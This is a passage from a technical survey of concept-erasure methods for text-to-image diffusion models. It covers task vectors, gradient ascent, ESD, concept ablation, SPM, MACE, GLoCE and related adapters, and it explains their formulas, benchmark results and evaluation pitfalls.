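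The slider result closest to suppression is a reduction in badly drawn hands. Gandikota and colleagues contrasted a description of realistic hands with one of "poorly drawn hands, distorted hands, misplaced fingers". Raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 SDXL images made without the slider and in 22% of 150 made with it.

A slider is an awkward tool for objects because an object like the Eiffel Tower has no opposite, whereas moving away from old age leads to youth. A user could contrast "Paris with the Eiffel Tower" against "Paris", so that the negative direction leads toward a city without the tower. But it is unclear what a model should draw if the user pushes further in that direction. The paper's main measurements use positive strengths.

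### Task vectors made for erasure

*Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies plain subtraction to Stable Diffusion but makes the task vector differently, by fine-tuning the U-Net on pictures of the target with an empty caption. If the target is Van Gogh's style, for example, the caption doesn't mention it, so the weights have to change until the model paints in that style unprompted. This avoids the problem of an adapter learning little because the model already knows the concept. It also means the subtraction doesn't depend on any particular wording.

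To see whether that independence matters, they built a tiny model that draws handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers, and removed the digit 0 in two ways. They trained one version to draw other digits when given the prompt for 0. For the other, they fine-tuned the model to draw only zeros and subtracted the resulting change from the original. The model was small enough to search systematically. With five possible values for each number, there are 390,625 prompts, and some made the first version draw a 0 with very high probability. The subtracted version was less likely to do so at every level of detail they searched.

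Choosing the strength is harder for Stable Diffusion because no one can search all its possible prompts. Pham and colleagues use textual inversion to learn 100 different embeddings that all make the original model draw the target, some close to its name and others far from it. They generate an image from each embedding with the edited model and record the highest CLIP similarity to the target's name. They also test six unrelated concepts, including chain saws and Picasso's art, and pick a strength that reasonably balances removing the target against preserving these concepts.

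Removing a concept without damaging others is difficult. At low strengths, the model stopped drawing the target when the prompt named it, but a newly learned embedding brought it back. Higher strengths prevented this but risked damaging unrelated concepts. Leaving parts of the U-Net unedited reduced the damage, but which parts to leave depended on the target. Removing Van Gogh's style required editing the whole U-Net, while a partial edit worked for French horns. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the method will work, and that removing many concepts may badly degrade the model.

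### Running the training backward

Ordinary training lowers the error of the noise prediction on pictures of a concept. Gradient ascent changes the weights in the opposite direction, so that the error rises. This is the same as minimising the usual loss with a minus sign in front:

L = −E[ ‖ε − e(zₜ, t, c(y))‖² ]

where y is a caption that names the target and c(y) is the encoded caption.

The minus sign creates a problem because a squared error can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. If one number in the true noise is 0.3 and the network predicts 0.2, the squared error is 0.01. A prediction of 10 gives an error of about 94, and a prediction of 1,000 gives nearly a million. The reversed loss therefore keeps falling as predictions get worse, even long after the target has disappeared from the pictures. The gradient also grows in proportion to the difference between the prediction and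 the true noise.

Ilharco and colleagues found that training CLIP backward lowered its accuracy on the target tasks more than subtraction did, but also ruined its accuracy on ImageNet. In GPT-2, backward training eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity from 16.4 to more than ten billion, so the model could no longer write coherent text.

The usual safeguard is to stop early. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models? (2025)* includes gradient ascent among the methods it compares on Stable Diffusion, with 500 generated images per concept. It limits training to 60 steps for most concepts and to 10 for English springer spaniels and garbage trucks. (ESD and its successors avoid the problem by giving the model a fixed prediction to imitate, so their loss has a minimum.)

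### Fuchi and Takagi: four images and eight seconds

*Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2024) reverses textual inversion. The method uses four photographs of the target and the same kind of caption templates as textual inversion, such as "a photo of the Eiffel Tower". Textual inversion lowers the error by changing one embedding, whereas this method raises it by changing weights in all the text encoder's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and in its last attention layer. The U-Net is unchanged, so the model should generate images as well as before and only interpret the target's name less well.

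Fuchi and Takagi train for only eight or ten updates. Each update uses two of the four photographs, so one pass through them, called an epoch, takes two updates. They use four epochs for proper nouns and five for common nouns. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most per update, here 0.00001, so no weight can change by much more than 0.0001 in total. The loss has no limit, so stopping early is what keeps the changes small.

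Removing Van Gogh's style took 7 to 8 seconds. In the same comparison, UCE, which computes new attention weights with a formula, took 10 minutes. ESD took an hour, and SPM, which trains an adapter to remove a concept, took two and a half hours.

Some concepts are harder to remove than others. Snoopy and the Eiffel Tower disappeared early in training, with the tower mostly gone after two epochs, but bananas lasted until the fifth. Fuchi and Takagi think common words are harder to remove because they appear more often in the training data. Churches and parachutes survived the whole procedure, and the researchers suggest that "church" has too wide a range of meanings to be removed by such a small change. Removal also depends on the photographs used. With two instead of four, the Eiffel Tower still appeared, though it was hard to make out in some images. When random noise replaced the photographs,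 the tower remained clearly recognisable.

The reversed loss trains the model to stop drawing a concept but doesn't specify what to draw instead. Snoopy becomes a dog, Grumpy Cat an ordinary cat and the Eiffel Tower some other tower. Fuchi and Takagi attribute this to the small size of the change, which shifts the encoded prompt only to a neighbouring meaning. Many other erasure methods require someone to choose an anchor concept as the replacement, and the choice can be poor. When UCE replaced Monet's style with "impressionism", the pictures still looked much like Monet's.

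Nobody chooses what replaces the removed concept, so the replacement is uncontrolled. When Fuchi and Takagi trained on four generated pictures instead of photographs, the Eiffel Tower turned into a building, and some outputs showed nothing identifiable. *Unlearning Concepts from Text-to-Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Tan, 2025) used the same method with generated pictures and put the altered encoder into LaVie, a video model that uses the same encoder as Stable Diffusion. In the resulting videos, Snoopy became the shadow of a wolf.

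Removing a concept may also affect related ones. After Fuchi and Takagi removed the Eiffel Tower, the model still drew cats and triumphal arches. It also drew a tower for "Tokyo Tower", and although the shape was wrong, the original model had got it wrong too. In Liu and Tan's video of a cat climbing Tokyo Tower, the tower turned into a generic building. Both papers rely mainly on sample pictures. Fuchi and Takagi also report CLIP scores, but argue that they are a poor measure of erasure.

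The choice of example images gives some control over what is removed. Liu and Tan removed the musical meaning of "jazz" by training on pictures of saxophones and performances, but the model could still show a person dancing jazz. Their method took about 100 seconds on an RTX 3070, a consumer graphics card, and required no training on video. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection (2026)* describes a later method that alters the text encoder and also transfers to Flux and to models with added LoRAs.

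### A low-rank version with four losses

*Few-Shot Concept Unlearning with Low Rank Adaptation (2025)* extends Fuchi and Takagi's method with a low-rank matrix and three more loss terms. It trains the last layers of CLIP's text encoder together with a change ΔP = ABᵀ to CLIP's projection matrix P, which maps encoded text into the space that text and pictures share. The rank is 8, a compromise between forgetting too little and damaging other concepts. Training runs for ten epochs on a small set of pictures of the target and minimises

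L = L(image) + λ₁L(retain) + λ₂L(forget) + λ₃L(size)

The λs are weights. Write f for the encoded prompt that names the target, g for an encoded prompt to preserve, and R for a set of random numbers. The terms are then, apart from averaging:

- L(image) = −‖ε − e(zₜ, t, f)‖², the reversed noise-prediction error
- L(retain) = ‖(P + ΔP)g − Pg‖², which should keep other prompts where they were
- L(forget) = ‖(P + ΔP)f − R‖², which pulls the target's prompt toward random numbers
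- L(size) = ‖ΔP‖, which keeps the change small

The forget term specifies where the target should move, which Fuchi and Takagi's loss does not. But the image term still has no lower limit, so training must remain short.

The retain term gives limited protection against changes to the encoder. In the paper's algorithm, Pg cancels and leaves ‖ΔPg‖², where g comes from the current encoder. The term therefore doesn't measure changes in g, even if training gives "lighthouse" a completely different one. The U-Net receives f directly, without P or ΔP, so the low-rank matrix can affect the images only through its influence on how the encoder's layers train.

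The paper tests three targets: the Taj Mahal, Mickey Mouse and Siberian huskies. Removal took 51 to 58 seconds. The table compares the method with three others, averaged over the three targets:

| Method | Rate at which a detector found the target | CLIP similarity to the target's name | Time (seconds) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.13 | 0.346 | 631 | 57 |
| EraseDiff | 0.05 | 0.319 | 786 | 1.4 |
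| Fuchi and Takagi | 0.03 | 0.295 | 76 | 174 |
| Low-rank method | 0.01 | 0.282 | 54 | 279 |

The lead over Fuchi and Takagi's method is small for a test with three targets. Their method took ten times as long here as in their own paper, so the times depend heavily on the hardware and set-up. For prompts it was meant to preserve, the low-rank method scored between 0.316 and 0.348 on CLIP similarity, but the paper gives no such scores for the original model or the other methods, so readers can't tell how much the method reduced similarity.

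FID is the weakest part of the evaluation. A low FID is normally better, but the paper treats a high one as success, on the grounds that pictures from an erased model should no longer resemble real pictures of the target. EraseDiff's FID of 1.4 would then mean that its pictures were almost indistinguishable from real ones of the target, yet the detector found the target at a rate of only 0.05. A model that produced only noise would score well on the detector, CLIP similarity, and FID read this way.

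## Adapters trained to remove a concept

Subtracting an adapter or training backward pushes the model away from a concept without specifying what it should draw instead. Most later methods train the model to match a specific noise prediction whenever a prompt names the concept. Most of the adapters that followed are based on two training targets from 2023.

### ESD and concept ablation

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built the effect of a negative prompt into the weights. Their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), keeps one copy of the model frozen and trains another. Write e for the frozen copy's noise prediction and e′ for the trained copy's. Training moves e′ toward a combination of two frozen predictions:

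e′(target) → e(empty) − η · [e(target) − e(empty)]

e(empty) is the prediction without a prompt. The bracket is the change in the prediction when the prompt is the target's name, which guidance normally amplifies. The minus sign moves the prediction in the opposite direction, and η, usually 1, sets how far.

Guidance then amplifies the reversal. Suppose the frozen model predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent with empty text and 0.3 with "Eiffel Tower". The trained copy learns to predict 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 with "Eiffel Tower". At a guidance scale of 7.5, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 in the original model. This assumes that training hasn't changed the prediction with empty text.

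ESD needs the target concept's name but no pictures. In each of 1,000 steps, the copy being trained partly generates an image of the concept. The frozen copy makes two predictions for the unfinished latent, one using the concept's name and one using blank text, and training moves the other copy toward a combination of them. At η = 0, this combination is the blank-text prediction. At η = 1, it lies beyond the blank-text prediction, on the opposite side from the prediction for the name. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, describes ESD as mapping the concept to blank text, which is strictly true only at η = 0.

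The effect depends on which weights change. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, and removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt includes his name. ESD-u trains all the other layers, which help draw a car even if the prompt doesn't contain the word "car". ESD-u removes a concept more broadly, but when the target was Van Gogh, it also removed some of his style from other artists' pictures. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for objects.

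"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tests both versions of its method, ESD-x and ESD-u, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For styles, 13 people looked at five works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a sixth picture was by the same artist. The artists' own works scored 3.85 on average, and Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21. Imitations scored 1.12 after ESD-x, 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 with the artist's name as a negative prompt.

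Objects were harder to remove cleanly. Removing French horns reduced the share of images in which a classifier recognised a French horn from 99.6% to 0.4%, but recognition of nine other classes also fell, from 75.8% to 49.4%. ESD sometimes removed only a distinctive part of an object, such as the cross on a church or the ribs of a parachute, and left the rest.

The formula doesn't specify a replacement for the erased concept, so it is hard to predict what the model will generate instead. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that when ESD was used to erase many celebrities at once, fewer of the resulting images contained a face.

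Concept ablation, which Kumari, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), does name a replacement. It trains the model to treat the target as an anchor concept:

e′(target) → e(anchor)

When the concept to remove is Grumpy Cat, the anchor that replaces it could be "cat", so a prompt for Grumpy Cat should produce an ordinary cat in the same scene. The method trains on pictures generated from prompts about the anchor. An additional loss term protects the anchor, because training could otherwise lower the main loss by changing how the model draws all cats.

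This replacement is more natural than ESD's, but it can leave too much of the target. Lu and colleagues used concept ablation to remove ten common kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, one at a time. CLIP still recognised the target in 98.3% of images, compared with 98.6% for the original model. They attribute this to the method removing particular features of a subject rather than the whole subject.

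### SPM: a rank-one adapter with a gate

ESD and concept ablation both retrain the model's own weights, so an operator with five models has to repeat the work five times. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, put the change into a separate adapter instead. They call it a semi-permeable membrane, or SPM, because it should block one concept and let others through. For a layer with weights W and input x, the output becomes

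y = Wx + (aᵀx) · b

This is a LoRA of rank 1, in which a is the single row of A and b is the single column of B. For the 640 × 768 matrix from the earlier example, a and b together have 1,408 numbers. An SPM for the whole U-Net adds about 0.05% to the model's size.

The first part of its training combines the two formulas above:

e′(target) → e(anchor) − η · [e(target) − e(anchor)]

This is ESD when the anchor is empty text, and concept ablation when η = 0. Lyu and colleagues mostly use empty text as the anchor, with η = 1, because a suitable anchor can be hard to choose, especially for a style.

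A second loss term protects other concepts. In each step, the program samples several encoded texts c and penalises any change in the model's predictions for them:

L(protect) = E[ ‖e′(c) − e(c)‖² ]

The method chooses a text with probability proportional to 1 − |cos(c, target)|, where the cosine measures how similar the text's encoding is to the target's. A text with a similarity of 0.2 is eight times as likely to be chosen as one with a similarity of 0.9. Synonyms can therefore change along with the target while distant concepts stay fixed, but closely related concepts also get little protection.

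Finally, a gate sets the adapter's strength for each prompt. The program computes the similarity between the prompt and the target's name in CLIP's text space, and the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. It multiplies the adapter's output by the larger of the two. The token share is used because a long prompt can contain the name but have low similarity to it. For example, "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh" but contains the whole name, so the adapter runs at full strength.

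Under this rule, if the target is "Eiffel Tower" and each word is one token, a prompt for "Tokyo Tower" contains half of the target's name and turns the adapter on to at least half strength. Whether the model can still draw Tokyo Tower then depends on how well the adapter distinguishes the two buildings. If a prompt describes the Eiffel Tower without using "Eiffel" or "Tower", the similarity score alone sets the adapter's strength.

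Lyu and colleagues tested SPM on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the cartoon dog Snoopy as the main target. They generated 800 images for each concept. In the last three columns, FID compares the edited model's images with the original model's, so a lower number means less unwanted change:

| Method | CLIP similarity to "Snoopy" | Change in Mickey Mouse (FID) | Change in dogs (FID) | Change in legislators (FID) |
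|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4 | – | – | – |
| ESD | 44.5 | 129.1 | 45.9 | 55.2 |
| Concept ablation | 59.8 | 110.9 | 96.4 | 55.7 |
| SPM | 55.5 | 28.4 | 10.1 | 7.4 |

SPM changed other concepts far less than ESD did, but it also removed less of Snoopy. CLIP classified about 80% of SPM's pictures as closer to "Snoopy" than to the replacement, compared with 22% of ESD's. Lyu and colleagues consider the removal sufficient because Snoopy no longer appears in the sample images.

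The results for styles are more convincing. Removing Van Gogh's style lowered similarity to it from 74.0 to 51.8 with SPM and to 50.6 with ESD. It also changed Picasso's style, by 35 with SPM and 95 with ESD. The researchers recommend doubling the gate's strength for styles.

SPM can even target a single artwork. After removing Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, the researchers used a program that detects copied images to compare the model's outputs from before and after the removal. The similarity was 0.04 out of 1 for *The Great Wave*, 0.77 for another Hokusai print, *Red Fuji*, and 0.99 for Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*.

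An SPM can also work in a model it wasn't trained on, as long as the layers have the same shapes and represent concepts in similar ways. Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and loaded them into version 1.5 and three popular community models. The target concepts mostly disappeared from the sample images. Cats, for example, were either missing or replaced by people, some with cat ears. The researchers report no removal rates for these models, and they had to double the strength of an adapter against nudity after it failed on one prompt. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL needed separately trained SPMs.

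SPM's training time doesn't grow with the number of models, which matters to a platform that hosts many variants of one model. For 20 concepts in five models, with 60 prompts per model, Lyu and colleagues put the total computing time at 24.5 hours for SPM, 40 for concept ablation and 70 for ESD.

### MACE: up to 100 concepts at once

The side effects of erasing a few concepts may be tolerable, but they add up when erasing 100. Lu and colleagues designed MACE (mass concept erasure) to remove many concepts from one model, and it works in three stages.

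The first stage deals with words around the target. These carry information about the target too, as the padding did in the example with glasses. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end of the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore changes the key and value matrices of cross-attention so that the surrounding words act as if the prompt had named something more general. For each matrix W, it finds the new matrix W′ that minimises

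Σ ‖W′f − Wg‖² + λ · Σ ‖W′p − Wp‖²

Here f is the encoded word "photo" next to "the Eiffel Tower", and g is the same word next to an anchor such as "a tower". The vectors p come from ordinary captions whose effect should stay the same, and λ is their weight. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer without any training:

W′ = (Σ W g fᵀ + λ Σ W p pᵀ) · (Σ f fᵀ + λ Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

The second stage trains one LoRA per concept to deal with the target's own words. The program generates eight images of the target and uses a segmentation model to mark where it appears. Training then reduces the attention from those places to the target's tokens:

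L = Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

A is the attention map for one token, M is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies them element by element. The sum runs over the target's tokens and the layers. Training each LoRA takes only 50 updates.

Most of these updates use time steps between 200 and 400 out of 1,000, when a picture is already 60 to 80% of the way from noise to image. Earlier in that process, a portrait of Bill Clinton is still a vague face that could become anyone's, so changing how the model handles that stage could also damage portraits of Bill Murray, whom the model should still be able to draw.

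The third stage merges the LoRAs into the model's weights. MACE solves another least-squares problem to keep the LoRAs from interfering with one another, much as Gu and colleagues did when they merged adapters for new subjects. The merged matrix also has to give nearly the same output as the original model on ordinary captions.

On the ten kinds of common object, with one removed at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP recognised the following shares of images (in percent):

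| Method | Target | Synonyms of the target | The other nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 |
| UCE | 13.5 | 23.2 | 98.5 |
| ESD-x | 26.9 | 31.6 | 97.3 |
| ESD-u | 18.3 | 16.3 | 86.8 |
| MACE | 8.5 | 10.5 | 97.4 |

The difference is larger when many concepts are erased. Lu and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles and used CLIP scores to measure how well images matched prompts naming these artists and 100 others. With ESD-x, the score fell from 29.6 to 20.9 for the erased artists and almost as much, from 28.9 to 21.2, for the others. MACE lowered the erased artists' score to 22.6 but left the others' at 28.6.

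A test that erased 100 celebrities shows the effect of the merging stage. Before erasure, a recognition program identified 96.5% of the people to erase and 93.9% of 100 people to keep. A weighted average of the LoRAs reduced these figures to 0.1% and 32.2%. The least-squares merger kept 61.8% of the second group recognisable, but left 18.7% of the erased people recognisable too. Concentrating training on the later drawing steps improved both results, to 4.3% of the erased people and 84.6% of those to keep.

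MACE still got worse at balancing removing some people and preserving others as the number of erased concepts rose from 10 to 100. Lu and colleagues warn that this could be an obstacle to erasing thousands.

### GLoCE: changing only part of the picture

A prompt can name both a concept to erase and one to keep. If the Eiffel Tower is to be erased and the prompt asks for it behind a red bicycle, the model should still draw the bicycle. SPM's gate can't treat the two concepts differently, because it sets one strength for the whole prompt. GLoCE, by Lee and colleagues, has a gate that acts separately at each location in the image.

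GLoCE builds its adapter without gradient training. The program generates a few images of the target concept and of an anchor concept, and records the vectors that pass through the image network at every location. It then computes the average vector for each concept and the main directions in which the vectors vary. Lee and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the variation, so small matrices are enough.

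When the gate is open, GLoCE replaces a location's vector x with

x′ = μ(anchor) + K · R · [x − μ(target)]

The two μs are the average vectors. R removes the target's 16 main directions, and K keeps only what lies along the anchor's two main directions. The new vector therefore starts from an average piece of the anchor and keeps a little of the original variation. (A strength setting, which is 1 in the main test, multiplies the whole expression.)

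The gate's value s lies between 0 and 1, and the layer outputs (1 − s)x + s·x′. To set up a gate for the Eiffel Tower, the program could subtract the average vector for towers in general and find the main direction in what remains. To score a location, it subtracts the same average from the location's vector and takes the squared length of the result along that direction. The program then scores Tokyo Tower and other similar concepts, and sets the threshold somewhat above their average peak score. Locations that show the Eiffel Tower should pass the threshold, while the bicycle and Tokyo Tower should not.

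Lee and colleagues tested this with prompts that named two celebrities, such as "a portrait of" one person and another. They erased 50 people from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept 100. The table gives the share of pictures in which a recognition program found each kind of person:

| Method | Erased person recognised (%) | Kept person recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 17.2 | 13.2 |
| UCE | 0 | 20.7 |
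| MACE | 9.5 | 81.8 |
| GLoCE | 1.2 | 95.2 |

ESD-x and UCE stopped the model from drawing most of the people they were meant to preserve. The gap between GLoCE and MACE is smaller when each prompt names only one person. In that test, GLoCE left 1.0% of the erased people and 88.4% of the others recognisable, compared with 3.3% and 84.6% for MACE.

GLoCE also removed 100 artists' styles, although a style covers the whole picture, and it worked in the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3. But *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that GLoCE lowers the quality of images of concepts close to the target, and proposes another training-free method that explicitly protects those concepts.

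### When an adapter should act, and on which weights

SPM's gate relies on the wording of the prompt, but UnGuide (2025) relies on the first few steps of image generation. It uses the guidance formula to combine predictions from the model with and without an erasing LoRA, and adjusts the guidance scale according to how stable those early steps are. The aim is for the LoRA to dominate when the prompt leads to the target concept and for the original model to dominate otherwise.

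Another option is to limit which weights the adapter can change. Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, first measure how strongly each weight affects the loss on pictures of the target. They then multiply the LoRA's change by a mask M that is 1 for the most influential weights and 0 for the rest:

W = W₀ + (BA) ⊙ M

Training adds a second loss term to concept ablation's objective to keep the predictions for other concepts close to the original model's. Mola and colleagues call this self-distillation, because the model learns from an earlier version of itself. The program gets the original predictions by switching the LoRA off, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory.

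They tested SPARE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of pictures labelled by both style and object. The removal columns give the share of images in which a classifier no longer recognised the target, and the other columns give its accuracy on concepts of the same kind (all in percent):

| Method | Styles removed | Other styles kept | Objects removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
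| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 |
| Concept ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 46.7 | 90.1 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.8 |
| SPARE | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.6 | 97.9 |

These very good results don't come from the mask, because Mola and colleagues ran the full benchmark with 0% sparsity, so the LoRA could change every weight it was attached to. In a smaller test on ten styles and ten objects, SPARE did slightly worse overall with half the weights masked, though it trained for only a third as many steps. SPARE also trained on the benchmark's pictures of the target and of other concepts, while ESD and SPM need only the target's name. These pictures probably explain much of SPARE's lead. Mola and colleagues say that the second loss is enough to prevent forgetting when suitable pictures are available, and they expect the mask to matter when they aren't.

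The paper also refines MACE's idea of training on particular drawing steps. The researchers switched the prompt while the model was drawing, to see when a concept becomes fixed. Changing "green apple" to "red apple" after 5 of 30 steps was too late to alter the colour, but changing "fox" to "dog" could still work halfway through. The best steps for training therefore depend on the target and its anchor. In seven short trials with styles, the target remained recognisable in 37% of images on average when training used all steps equally, and in 31% when it used steps chosen this way. The gain is modest and the test was small, and someone has to judge the switched pictures before training.

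### Broad concepts

A LoRA learns one fixed change to the model's weights. That may be enough to remove a narrow concept such as the Eiffel Tower, but "sports" covers swimming pools, football crowds and chess boards. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gaussian Core LoRA* that a single change averages the corrections these different cases need. If the change is weak, the model still generates some of them, and if it is strong, it damages similar harmless concepts.

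Their method collects many prompts about the target, encodes them and fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which sorts the prompts into overlapping clusters. "Sports" might have one cluster for water and another for stadiums. For a new prompt with features z, the weight change is

ΔW(z) = g(z) · B · C(z) · A

A and B are the usual LoRA matrices, which all clusters share. C is a small square matrix between them, computed from the prompt's position among the clusters. An ordinary LoRA is equivalent to setting C to the identity matrix, which pairs each row of A with one column of B. Here, C varies with the prompt and can combine the same rows and columns differently, so each kind of prompt gets its own correction. C can only move a limited distance from the identity, which keeps the corrections related.

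The factor g(z) is a gate. It depends on the prompt's distance r from the nearest cluster, scaled so that r = 1 is the cluster's edge:

g = σ((1 − r) / 0.2)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A prompt halfway to the edge gets 92% of the adapter's strength, one at the edge gets 50%, and one twice as far away as the edge gets less than 1%.

The anchors also vary with the training prompt. A language model writes each anchor by removing the target concept from the prompt and keeping the rest of the scene. Training then adjusts the adapter so that the image model's prediction for the original prompt matches the prediction for the anchor.

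Gong and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven broad categories of unwanted content, such as violence and hate. On average, a classifier flagged 33.1% of the original model's images, 10.9% after ESD-x, 6.1% after MACE and 4.6% with Gaussian Core LoRA. The best earlier method, which also uses prototypes of the target, reached 5.0%. Gaussian Core LoRA had a clearer advantage in preserving other content, with an FID of 22.6 on ordinary captions, compared with 26.5 for that method and 38.5 for MACE. These averages don't separate the gate's contribution from that of the changing correction.

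### Flow-matching models

Nearly all the results above come from Stable Diffusion 1.x. ESD's formula carries over to flow matching, but it is less clear which weights to change in models without separate cross-attention layers.

EraseAnything targets flow-matching models. It trains a LoRA with an added penalty on attention to the target's tokens, much as MACE does, and treats removing the target and preserving other concepts as two linked training problems. Ziv and Sharif cite it as evidence that erasure needs extra care in flow-matching models. Gong and colleagues also applied their adapter to Flux and SDXL.

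### From hundreds of concepts to thousands

A company might want to block thousands of trademarked characters. Lyu and colleagues estimate that drawing one image with SPM takes about 3 seconds plus 0.15 seconds for each concept. At that rate, 1,000 SPMs would add two and a half minutes to every image. They would also take up half as much space as the model. The program could save time by skipping adapters whose gates are nearly closed, but it would still have to store them all. MACE avoids the extra time and storage by merging its LoRAs, but someone still has to train one for every concept.

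*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues) reduces the number of adapters by grouping related targets. For example, jays, macaws and bald eagles share one adapter under the heading "bird". A language model forms the groups. As in MACE, training suppresses attention to all the targets in a group.

Erasing many members of a category also damages the category itself, and grouping doesn't solve this. When Tu and colleagues erased 10, 30 and then 50 celebrities, Stable Diffusion got worse at drawing an ordinary person. To protect a category such as "bird", they choose the LoRA's matrix A in advance, with rows at right angles to the encoded descriptions of "bird", and train only B. The adapter then adds nothing to the layer's output for a bird in general.

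Training B can't undo this protection. If ordinary training would change the full matrix by ΔW, training only B changes it by

ΔW · AᵀA

The factor AᵀA removes every input direction outside the row space of A, including those for "bird". The adapter then has to erase macaws using only what distinguishes them from birds in general. This should protect the broader category, but protection is guaranteed only for the layer's response to descriptions like those used to build A.

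None of these tests removes more than about 100 concepts at once, so they don't show whether adapters can erase thousands without serious damage.

### What the gate, the low rank and the anchor contribute

Low rank makes an adapter small and easy to move between models, but it doesn't make erasure precise. Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs to remove Mickey Mouse with and without their two safeguards, the protective loss and the gate. As before, a lower FID means less change:

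| Safeguards | CLIP similarity to "Mickey" (originally 71.9) | Change in Snoopy (FID) | Change in legislators (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 103.5 | 60.6 |
| Protective loss | 53.7 | 50.3 | 27.3 |
| Gate | 54.1 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| Both | 63.0 | 31.3 | 10.7 |

Without safeguards, a rank-1 adapter changed pictures of legislators about as much as ESD did when it removed Snoopy. With both safeguards on, raising the rank from 1 to 8 did not consistently change removal or side effects.

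The gate and the protective loss each cut the side effects by about half or more, but they also left the pictures more similar to "Mickey". With both, the similarity fell by 9 points, compared with 26 without them. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to backgrounds and other parts of the picture, since Mickey himself no longer appears in their samples.

GLoCE's gate offers a better trade-off. Without it, the share of kept people that the recognition program could identify dropped from 95.2% to 74.8%, while the share of identifiable erased people fell only from 1.2% to 0.7%. The gate responds to what is forming at each location, so it can stay closed over most of the picture and still open fully over the target. However, the image generator has to keep running the gate because an operator can't merge it into ordinary weights, and anyone who has the files of an open-weight model can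 leave it out.

The anchor determines what appears in the target's place, and it can also help remove the target. When Lee and colleagues left out the shift toward the anchor's average vector, GLoCE let through 6.7% of the erased people instead of 1.2%. A poor anchor can hinder removal, as when UCE replaced Monet's style with "impressionism". Mola and colleagues suspect that their results depend on the choice of anchor, but they haven't tested this. They picked each anchor at random from concepts of the same kind, and in one case replaced Van Gogh's style with a style called "Meta Physics".

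## How suppression is tested, and what else it changes

After an operator erases the Eiffel Tower from a model, prompts that name the tower may no longer produce it, but prompts that describe it still might. Tokyo Tower may also have disappeared, or every picture may look slightly worse. Each problem needs its own test, because a method can pass one and fail another. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that early studies often relied on a few prompts naming the target and a general measure of image quality. Newer studies also test paraphrases, neighbouring concepts and prompts that combine several things.

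### Counting pictures that show the target

The most direct test is to generate many images from prompts that name the target and count how many still show it. The counting is usually automated with a classifier, a face-recognition program or a vision-language model that answers a question about each image.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on the detector used. After applying ESD to FLUX Dev, a version of Flux that generates images in 50 steps, Ziv and Sharif ran two common nudity detectors on its images. One flagged 5.7% of them and the other 32.5%. Such detectors can help rank methods, but neither figure reliably estimates how often erasure fails.

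Artistic styles are harder to recognise than objects. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings. It identified the style of 85.4% of unseen paintings, but only 56.7% of pictures from a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on the same collection. If this classifier doesn't find Van Gogh's style in a picture, that is weak evidence that erasure removed it. For their benchmark, the researchers therefore put 400 photographs of 20 kinds of object through 60 style filters and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results before erasing anything. A classifier then recognised the styles in generated images with 98% accuracy. But the model has only just learned these styles, from a small and very uniform set of pictures, so they may be easier or harder to remove than a style it learned from the web.

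Measured suppression also depends on how many images are generated per prompt. When Ziv and Sharif applied ESD to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the stricter detector (the one with fewer flags) flagged 8.2% of images. But when they generated five images per prompt, at least one was flagged for 26.5% of prompts. If failures were equally likely for every prompt, this figure would be about 35%, so failures must cluster in certain prompts.

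Counting also doesn't measure what appears in the target's place. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues used ESD to remove objects, the resulting pictures showed wavy textures with no identifiable object, so the classifier mostly labelled them "sea" or "trees". ESD therefore seemed to do badly at removing the sea.

### The Eiffel Tower by CLIP score

Many studies use a CLIP score instead of a yes-or-no count. CLIP turns the image into a vector i and the text into a vector t, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

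CLIP score = (i · t) / (‖i‖ ‖t‖)

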